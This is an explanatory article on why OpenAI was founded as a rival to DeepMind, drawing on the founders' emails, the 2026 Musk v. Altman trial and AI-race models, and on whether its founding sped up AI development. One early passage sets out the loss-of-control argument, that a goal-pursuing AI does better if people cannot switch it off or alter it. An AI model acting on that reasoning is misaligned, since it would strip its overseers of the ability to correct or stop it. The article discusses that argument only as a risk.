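# OpenAI's founding as a rival to DeepMind, and whether it sped up the AI race

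## Why did Musk and Altman found OpenAI?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes ChatGPT. Eleven people founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but several of them thought it might be extremely dangerous. They went ahead because they expected someone to build AGI anyway and did not want it to be Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before.

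Some AI safety researchers now cite OpenAI's founding as a mistake to learn from. They argue that people who were afraid of where AI was heading set up a second serious contender and so helped start an AI race, in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because it fears that another will get there first. To judge that argument, we need to know what the founders feared and how much that fear motivated them. This is easier to find out than it would be for most companies, because a lawsuit has made much of their private correspondence public.

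### The founders, their rival and their fears

Four of OpenAI's founders matter most here. Elon Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and supplied most of the early money. Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young startups. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever was a researcher at Google and one of the three people who built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously.

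The rival was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014, which gave the small laboratory access to the computers and income of one of the world's richest companies.

In 2015 nobody knew how to build AGI, and the worry was about what would happen once somebody did. One danger is loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Roughly, a system that pursues a goal will usually do better at it if people do not switch it off or alter it, and a system much cleverer than its makers may be able to stop them from doing either. The makers therefore have to get the goal right before the system becomes that clever, and nobody knew how. Musk told a jury in 2026 that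 such a system was like a "very smart child" whose parents cannot control it once it has grown up, but can instill honesty and integrity beforehand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

The other danger is that whoever controls advanced AI will dominate everyone else. This could happen without the AI misbehaving, since an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would be the best tool for gaining that power.

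These two worries lead to different strategies. Someone who mainly fears losing control has reason to want few developers, working slowly, while someone who mainly fears domination has reason to want several, so that no single one wins. OpenAI's founders had both worries and rarely distinguished between them in their emails.

### How the emails came out

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after failing to get control of the organization. OpenAI later created a for-profit arm and took large investments from Microsoft. In February 2024 Musk sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had paid for. OpenAI responded in March with a blog post full of Musk's emails. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that the post was meant to show he had supported a for-profit turn and had insisted on raising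 billions.

Musk took the case to federal court that August, and court filings in November 2024 made many more messages public. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, cites the court documents as the source of Altman's first email to Musk about the project. OpenAI (2024) published another batch on 13 December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines the filings and blog posts in chronological order.

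Each side released the documents that helped its case, and some passages are still redacted. When Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's private journal, which they had obtained through the lawsuit, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of cherry-picking. Gaps in the record therefore prove little. The founders' writing from 2015 is better evidence, since it predates their dispute by years.

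### The emails of 2015 and 2016

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI," and thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world, that the staff earn startup-like rewards if the project worked, and that the project support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation."

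The email is very short, considering what it led to. Altman did not explain why anyone might want to stop AI or what was wrong with Google, and evidently expected Musk to know.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would build "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment," which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement." He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. He proposed a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it was unclear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide." The researchers' financial upside would come from YC's investments, not from what they built, which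 Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also suggested holding back a planned public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Altman seems to have thought that a well-meaning group should develop advanced AI first and then share the benefits. This was an odd plan for distributing power, because five wealthy men would have decided the hard cases, and aiming to be first committed the laboratory to winning the race.

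By November the founders were working out the laboratory's legal structure. On the 20th Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' contracts to refer to the rule. Musk did not comment on the bylaw. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he doubted that it should be a nonprofit, suggesting an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

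Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Brockman hoped OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company." Musk liked the draft but wanted a larger sum than the $100 million being discussed, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending." He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment, which he said was "real," and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Musk ultimately gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who later went to Tesla, told Musk in 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses were around $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting computing.

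Musk and Altman traded versions of the release's opening paragraphs on 8 December. Musk promised to spread AI widely so that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated." Altman wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few." Neither of them mentioned in these drafts that AI might escape human control. But Musk also wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," so the omission is weak evidence that they weren't worried about it.

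OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December. The same day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind planned to lure the new staff away. That afternoon, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

Musk's private messages about DeepMind became more alarmed over the winter. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that its chance of "creating a deep mind" within two or three years had probably risen above 10%, though it was perhaps still below 50%. Sutskever replied that nobody could build such a thing yet because "we lack key ideas." Three days later, answering a question from Brockman about salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy." He cited nothing that DeepMind had said or published, so the phrase is evidence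 only of what he thought Hassabis and his colleagues believed.

Two statements from that spring come closest to an official reason. In March, Brockman drafted answers for *Wired*, which had asked whether the best defense against a dangerous AI in private hands was to give AI to as many people as possible. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check," but he did not claim to have all the answers. In April, Musk drafted a reply to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote that it was wise to approach AI with caution and to spread its power widely, so that no single company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

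### September 2017: the same fear, turned on Musk

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. The founders began to design a for-profit company, and their talks turned into an argument about who would control it.

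Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever seemed to consider it non-negotiable that no single person have absolute control of AGI. Brockman understood that Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. On 13 September Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He described a board that would grow to perhaps sixteen members and leave him with about a quarter of the influence.

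A week later, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, signing for Brockman as well. He said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he did not want that, but they had concluded otherwise during the negotiation because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship," and told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to."

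They challenged Altman too, saying they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from raising the matter of control sooner.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

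### What Musk and Altman told the court

The case came to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk, the first witness, traced OpenAI's founding to a 2015 quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said, as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk said Page used the word for someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk then considered what the opposite of Google would be and settled on "an open-source nonprofit." He also told the jury that Google at the time had all the money, computers and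 talent in AI. "There was no counterbalance," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Altman testified on 12 May that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was a belief that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ortutay and O'Brien also report what he called a "particularly hair-raising moment," when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

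Each man's account suits his side of the case. Musk, who was suing over profit, blamed a careless and greedy corporation and argued that AI would be safe only in the hands of people with no profit to seek. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he then admitted that xAI, the AI company he started in 2023, is run for profit. Altman, who had to answer a charge of greed, said the danger was one man, Musk, having too much control. The 2015 emails partly support both accounts. They show the distrust of Google that Musk described, though none in the compilation mentions Page. They also show that Altman wanted to keep power spread out, though in May 2015 he was worried about a company rather than one man, and he was inviting Musk to take part.

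The court did not decide between them. On 18 May a nine-person jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. He added that he thought the evidence of a breach was strong. The judge had also ruled the danger of human extinction outside the scope of the trial, so the court did not decide whether the founders' fears were reasonable.

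The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No outlet appears to have reported a notice of appeal in this case by early December 2026. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal in July, but in a separate suit.

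### Three motives

Of the possible motives, the documents best support fear of concentrated power. It appears in Altman's June 2015 plan, both launch drafts and Musk's April 2016 statement, in private messages as well as public ones. The September 2017 email is the most persuasive evidence, because in it Sutskever and Brockman raised the same concern about Musk, their own patron, and lost his money as a result. The evidence that this fear motivated Musk himself is weaker. He plainly feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, but if he had objected to anyone holding that much power, he would not have bargained so hard to start with a majority, even one he expected to shrink.

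Fear of losing control of AI was prominent in Musk's testimony, but there is less written evidence of it than that would suggest. Altman's opening question, whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, makes little sense unless he saw some reason to stop it. The proposed safety bylaw is also evidence of this fear, as is Sutskever's January 2016 reply to a critic of openness, in which he took seriously the possibility of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. But nobody in the 2015 emails describes how people might lose control of an AI or proposes research to prevent it. The founders probably shared the fear and saw no need to repeat it to one another. Even so, their 2015 plans have much more to do with who would own AGI than with how to keep it under control.

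Rivalry appears throughout the emails and is the hardest of the three to interpret. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google. Musk certainly wrote like a competitor. But anyone who believed that AGI was coming regardless, and that Google was the wrong owner, would also have wanted to beat Google, so we can't tell from talk of winning by itself whether he was motivated by ambition or fear. Conduct that neither fear explains is better evidence. Musk's repeated attempts to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which Altman described in court, are hard to reconcile with a wish to keep AGI out of the hands of any one company.

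The founders probably did not all have the same mix of motives. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. Brockman replied that night with plans for a major expansion, but he also argued for putting more work into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

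## How can a warning about AI lead someone to build it?

In his first email to Musk, Altman wrote that he thought nobody could stop AI, and within a few sentences he proposed building it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the same step in general terms, probably before the email became public.

### Kulveit's argument

In *Talking publicly about AI risk*, Kulveit (2023) drew on a year of explaining the subject to Czech newspapers, radio and television. He advised against stirring up what he called the doom memeplex, a group of ideas that help one another spread. The ideas in this one are that advanced AI is coming and that it will probably kill everyone. He doubted that terror helps anyone think clearly about the problem, and he thought such ideas were much easier to summon than to control. He added, without explanation, that they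 were partly in a "symbiotic relationship" with the ideas driving the race to build AGI.

When a reader asked what he meant, Kulveit started from two claims that people who warn of doom usually make together. One is that AI systems will become powerful enough, within our lifetimes, to take over the world or kill everyone. The other is that building them is "highly convergent," by which he meant roughly that many paths lead to such systems, so somebody will build them. He said a certain type of person who accepts both claims feels pulled toward "being in this game," because it seems much better to have "the risk-aware, pro-humanity player" at the front than somebody else.

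The second claim matters most here. Someone who thinks AI is deadly but avoidable has good reason to campaign against it. Once it seems unavoidable, the only question left is who builds it, and people tend to consider themselves cautious. This leads to the counterweight argument, which holds that a careful developer should join the race so that a less trusted one does not win alone.

Kulveit's example was OpenAI. He argued that Musk's safety concerns, by leading to its founding, "likely did more to advance AGI" than all the advocacy up to then by accelerationists like Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who had forecast and welcomed superhuman AI for decades. Kulveit offered no measurement, and it is hard to think of one. The comparison is a little lopsided, since it sets a laboratory with a billion-dollar pledge against books and lectures. It also depends on whether OpenAI changed the pace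 of AI development at all. Kulveit said he was not claiming that the memetic view was the main useful one or the one people should mainly take.

He published the post on 21 April 2023, nearly a year before OpenAI released the first of Musk's emails in March 2024. Although he apologized in his reply for the delay, he probably wrote it in 2023 as well, because the newest systems he mentioned were ChatGPT and GPT-4. He quoted no emails and did not need them, because Musk's fear of AI was already well known.

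If Kulveit did write first, the emails are a fair test of his account, and they mostly support it. Altman's reasoning in May 2015 is almost exactly what Kulveit described. But Kulveit may have named the wrong fear. The founders' emails dwell on who would own AGI, and people with that worry feel a stronger pull toward building it. Someone who fears a bad owner can see getting there first as the solution, but if the danger is that nobody can control the system, getting there first helps only a developer who has found out how to control it.

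### How AI products spread the fear

Kulveit thought the influence also ran the other way, because the more people see of an AI race, the more easily they can imagine AI doom. He guessed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done more to spread that worry than all earlier AI safety outreach combined. He had some evidence from his own interviews. After those products came out, he no longer had to persuade journalists that powerful AI was plausible, and a decent fraction of the people he talked to privately admitted they were concerned.

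Another post that April, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, made Kulveit's line about symbiosis its main claim. It argued that "AI Doomerism helps accelerate AI capabilities" and that better AI in turn spreads doomerism, the belief that AI is very likely to kill us. The title alludes to a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents. The blogger Scott Alexander had used the parasite in 2014 as an image for controversies in which each side's anger feeds the other's.

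The author gave seven pieces of evidence but was not sure that they added up to a true or useful picture. The best of them for the effect of AI products on fear concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing for many years that AI would probably destroy humanity. He got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had made large advances. That fits the claim well, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that editors take a warning more seriously once the technology exists.

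There is less evidence that fear speeds up AI. The author suggested that engineers who hear about AI doom might decide the work is fascinating or inevitable, and that investors might see a huge opportunity. One reader joked that investors would think a machine strong enough to kill us all must be strong enough to make us billionaires. The investor in the joke ignores the warning and hears only that the technology will be powerful, whereas the recruit Kulveit described believes the warning and wants to prevent a disaster. Both may happen, but OpenAI's founding is an example of the process Kulveit described.

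### Altman, Yudkowsky and Thiel

Only one item on the list came from a founder of an AI company. Altman had written on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," and gave him some of the credit for OpenAI's existence. If Altman is right, the most prominent person warning of AI doom helped bring about a company he later condemned.

Altman is well placed to say what influenced him, but nobody could verify that Yudkowsky did more than "anyone else," and the remark was partly a jab at a harsh critic. Altman's first email to Musk doesn't mention Yudkowsky or any other writer. A reader of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* who was unsure about Altman's account still thought OpenAI was at least somewhat "downstream" of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a more modest and believable claim.

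Another reader later extended the story to DeepMind. Before founding it, Shane Legg had commented on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky wrote for, and had won a cash prize from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Legg also took part in the 2010 Singularity Summit, where, according to this reader, he and Hassabis were introduced to Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who became DeepMind's first major backer. The reader cited Altman's tweet and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

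OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, which had found funding at a gathering of people who worried about AI. This does not show that a warning led anyone to build AI. Legg was already working on general intelligence and did much to popularize the term AGI, and Thiel could have invested simply because he expected the company to succeed. The reader thought Legg and the early writers on AI risk came out of the same milieu, which seems about right. People who feared AGI went to the same conferences as people who wanted to build it, and some people both feared it and wanted to build it.

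By then OpenAI had become a stock example in these circles. When someone on the discussion site LessWrong complained that AI safety advocates would not engage with billionaires, a commenter on *catching the eye of sauron* answered that the last time someone "engaged" Musk, "we got OpenAI." But when asked for general evidence that doomerism drives AI progress, people mostly cite a few companies. One skeptical reader of the Toxoplasma post could name only OpenAI, Anthropic (which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021) and a new Musk venture, and wondered whether there was anything else on that scale.

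### Which belief fulfilled itself?

Kulveit wrote that shared pictures of the future can work as blueprints or self-fulfilling prophecies. A self-fulfilling prophecy is, loosely, a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. The sociologist Merton (1948), who coined the term, defined it more narrowly in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his definition, the belief must begin as "a false definition of the situation" and prompt new behavior that makes it true. His example is an invented bank that is sound until depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

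In another of Merton's examples, one closer to AI, two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable." Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, weapons pile up, and the expectation of war helps bring it on. He also warned that the prophet will then point to events as proof of having been right. The intense competition that followed OpenAI's founding therefore does not show that its founders were right in 2015 to think it unavoidable.

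It is hard to judge whether a forecast was "false at first." Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposed that the belief need only be "false or arbitrary," and called a belief arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Applying this test means judging what would have happened if people had believed something else. He also required that at least some of the people involved fail to see their own part in the result. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so he did not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

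Whether OpenAI's founding was a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on which of the founders' beliefs we test. They were right that someone was trying to build AGI, since DeepMind had been at it for five years and had Google's money. But a race needs more than one competitor, so if the founders expected a race, they helped to create it by entering. That belief was self-fulfilling, provided that nobody else would have challenged DeepMind in much the same way. Some of the founders may have meant to prevent a race. Brockman hoped in November 2015 that OpenAI could enter as a neutral group, so he at least does not seem to have expected it to make the competition worse.

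Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI may be the best candidate for a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the people who most want to stop a technology decide that nobody can, and build it instead, its opponents lose some of their most capable allies and its developers gain them. We can't tell whether the belief was false in 2015, but it discouraged attempts to stop AI, which were the only thing that might have tested it.

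The founders believed Google would win, so they set up a competitor, which made a Google victory less likely. Merton called this kind of prediction a "suicidal prophecy" because it changes people's behavior and so fails to come true.

That leaves the belief that AI is dangerous. Fear alone cannot make a machine harder to control, but it can make an accident more likely if it starts a race in which developers take less care. The race would add to whatever danger already existed. Merton's bank was sound before the rumor, whereas nobody knows whether AI was safe before the warnings. The Toxoplasma post noted that fear of AI could speed up its development whether or not the fear was justified. If it was justified, the founders' warning was true from the start and their response made matters worse, which differs from what Merton described, a false belief that makes itself true.

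### When does it help to join a race?

An invented example shows how a sensible founder could go wrong. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% if the existing laboratory builds AGI first and 70% if a new, more careful one does. The new laboratory would have a 30% chance of building it first. If it enters, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%, so entering seems to raise the chance by six percentage points.

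This assumes that the old laboratory behaves as it did before it had a rival. Suppose instead that competition makes both laboratories hurry, which cuts each one's chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. The total is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, which is worse than the 50% chance if the founder had not started a second laboratory, even though the founder is more careful.

In general, entering changes the chance of a good outcome by *p*(*b* − *a*) − *d*. Here *a* is the chance with the old laboratory alone, *b* is the chance with the new one if nobody hurries, *p* is the new one's chance of being first, and *d* is how much hurrying lowers the chance of a good outcome for both. The founder's advantage counts only if the founder wins, but the harm from hurrying applies whoever wins. With these numbers, entry is a mistake if hurrying lowers the chance by more than six points.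 But *d* could also be negative, if a careful newcomer shamed the old laboratory into taking more care, and entry would then look better than it did in the first calculation.

Now suppose a third developer trusts neither of the other two. It sees a 46% chance of a good outcome, thinks it could offer 66%, and gives itself a 30% chance of being first, so it expects to add six points. If its arrival also lowers every developer's chance of a good outcome by another ten points, the total falls to 42%. The world is worse off after each new entry, even though each newcomer is safer than the developers it joins. If the third developer has overestimated its own caution and is no safer than the others, the total falls to 36%. This mistake is a real risk because the people who think most highly of their own caution are the most likely to enter.

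Something like this happened in 2023, when Musk, having fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI.

The example assumes that competition makes developers hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, published two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to work out how much they would hurry. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability largely decides the race when *µ* is high, but a team can gain a lot by lowering *s* when *µ* is low.

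Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity." At *e* = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams choose the safety level at which the expected gain and the added risk balance, *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with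 two teams and 67% with three. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The founders' dread of a DeepMind victory corresponds to enmity in this model. The more a team sees a rival's success as a catastrophe, the more risk it will accept to prevent it, even if it fully understands the technology's dangers. Armstrong and his two colleagues, one of whom was Bostrom, recommended building trust and encouraging teams to merge. Bostrom's book the following year did much to spread the fear of AI.

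Adding a team can make the race safer or more dangerous. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at one half, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 3.1% at *µ* = 4, but raises it from about 56% to 63% at *µ* = 1. Even the favorable case does little to justify founding OpenAI, because its founders by their own account faced a single leader, and a team with no competitors has no reason in this model to skimp on safety.

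But the model cannot show whether the founders were right to enter the race, because it leaves out their main reason for entering. They thought that they would be more careful than Google, or at least better owners of the result, whereas all the model's teams are equally willing to trade safety for speed, and any of them can avoid disaster by taking full precautions. The model is more useful for estimating how much hurrying raises the risk of disaster, which depends heavily on how much a team gains by cutting corners. With two fully hostile teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance of disaster is zero when *µ* is 2, 10% when it is 1.8 and 50% when it is 1. In 2015, when by Sutskever's account the field still lacked key ideas, nobody could have said which of these values was closest to the truth.

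## Did OpenAI's founding speed up AI development?

Kulveit's claim that OpenAI did so much to advance AGI depends on what would have happened if nobody had founded it. We can't observe that, but we can follow what OpenAI did and how other companies reacted, and ask at each step whether somebody else would have done the same thing a little later.

OpenAI's founding could have sped up AI development in three ways. It could have accelerated research, so that better AI existed sooner. It could have led to AI being released to the public sooner, even if the research would have arrived on the same date without OpenAI. It could also have intensified competition, so that every company spent more and hurried more. People often treat these as a single effect, but the evidence for earlier release and fiercer competition is much better than the evidence for earlier research.

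### The contest for researchers

On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it." In emails collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he described DeepMind "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year immediately. Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering and asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, which Sutskever soon did.

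On 21 February 2016, Brockman listed what OpenAI and its competitors were paying or offering. OpenAI had first offered the founding team salaries of $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 and asked everyone to promise to ignore counteroffers. New recruits were getting $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch, a researcher OpenAI wanted, $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Apple was offering $550,000 in cash. The one DeepMind offer Brockman listed was lower, at $250,000. Musk told Brockman to offer more, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind."

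OpenAI raised pay because it expected DeepMind to try to hire away its staff, but Altman was passing on a rumor, and the emails do not establish that DeepMind made the offers. OpenAI did not start the bidding, since the big companies were mostly paying far more than it was. The best sign that it pushed pay up elsewhere is Brockman's passing mention of the numbers Google "threw at Ilya" to keep Sutskever.

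When a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, Google loses what OpenAI gains. The move speeds up AI development only if the researcher then does something that Google would not have done, or would have done later.

### The bet on scale

OpenAI eventually set itself apart by building very large language models, but nobody there seems to have planned this at the start. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of computers played "a less important role." He added that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now." By July 2017 he was asking for thousands more processors.

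The new models used a design from Google called the transformer, which eight researchers there published in June 2017. A transformer is a neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, which makes it much easier to train on many chips in parallel. OpenAI used the design for GPT in 2018 and then built increasingly large versions. The table compares some of the main language models of the period by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network.

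| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.12 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |

OpenAI made the jump to GPT-3 because of patterns that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next word. If *C* is the computing used in training, and the developer divides it well between a larger model and more text, the loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of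 11%. These gains are small but predictable, so a laboratory could estimate what a much larger budget would achieve before spending it. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017, but OpenAI acted on them more boldly.

That boldness plausibly gave OpenAI a lead of between six months and two years on this one result, GPT-3. Between BERT and Turing-NLG, the largest model in the table grew fiftyfold in sixteen months. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of November 2020, six months after OpenAI did. Six months is probably too short an estimate, because the other labs were partly responding to GPT-2. Huawei took eleven months to match GPT-3's size and DeepMind took eighteen, and both had GPT-3 to learn from.

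A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability, though. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters by training on much more text. OpenAI's scaling laws had favored models that were too large for their data, so DeepMind's correction was an important advance in its own right.

The money for all this came largely from Microsoft. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million and would advise Microsoft on what to deploy in its cloud. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recalled that the relationship began that year with an email from Musk asking for credits, and that Altman came back in 2019 with the scaling-laws paper as evidence that large language models could work. But Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019,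 six months before the paper came out, so Altman may have shown Nadella early results.

Microsoft also had a reason to invest in AI that did not depend on OpenAI. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become very worried about how far the company trailed Google in large-scale machine learning. The email, which came out years later in the US government's antitrust case against Google, suggests that Microsoft would have tried to catch up anyway and that OpenAI offered a quicker way.

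### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so the launch depended little on any new discovery. OpenAI had trained the model further on people's ratings of its answers, added a simple chat window and let anyone use it for free.

A Reuters story, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), reported that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Anthropic has said that it had trained the first version of Claude that spring but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

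Rushing out ChatGPT may have given the public a chatbot only a few months sooner. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and it would probably have offered a public chatbot by then anyway. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to expanding.mind's *Empire of AI*, an outline of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, and after that no large technology company could ignore it.

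Google already had chatbots that it had not released. It described Meena in January 2020 and announced the more capable LaMDA in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind this work, frustrated by the company's caution, left to found Character.AI. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers would damage its reputation.

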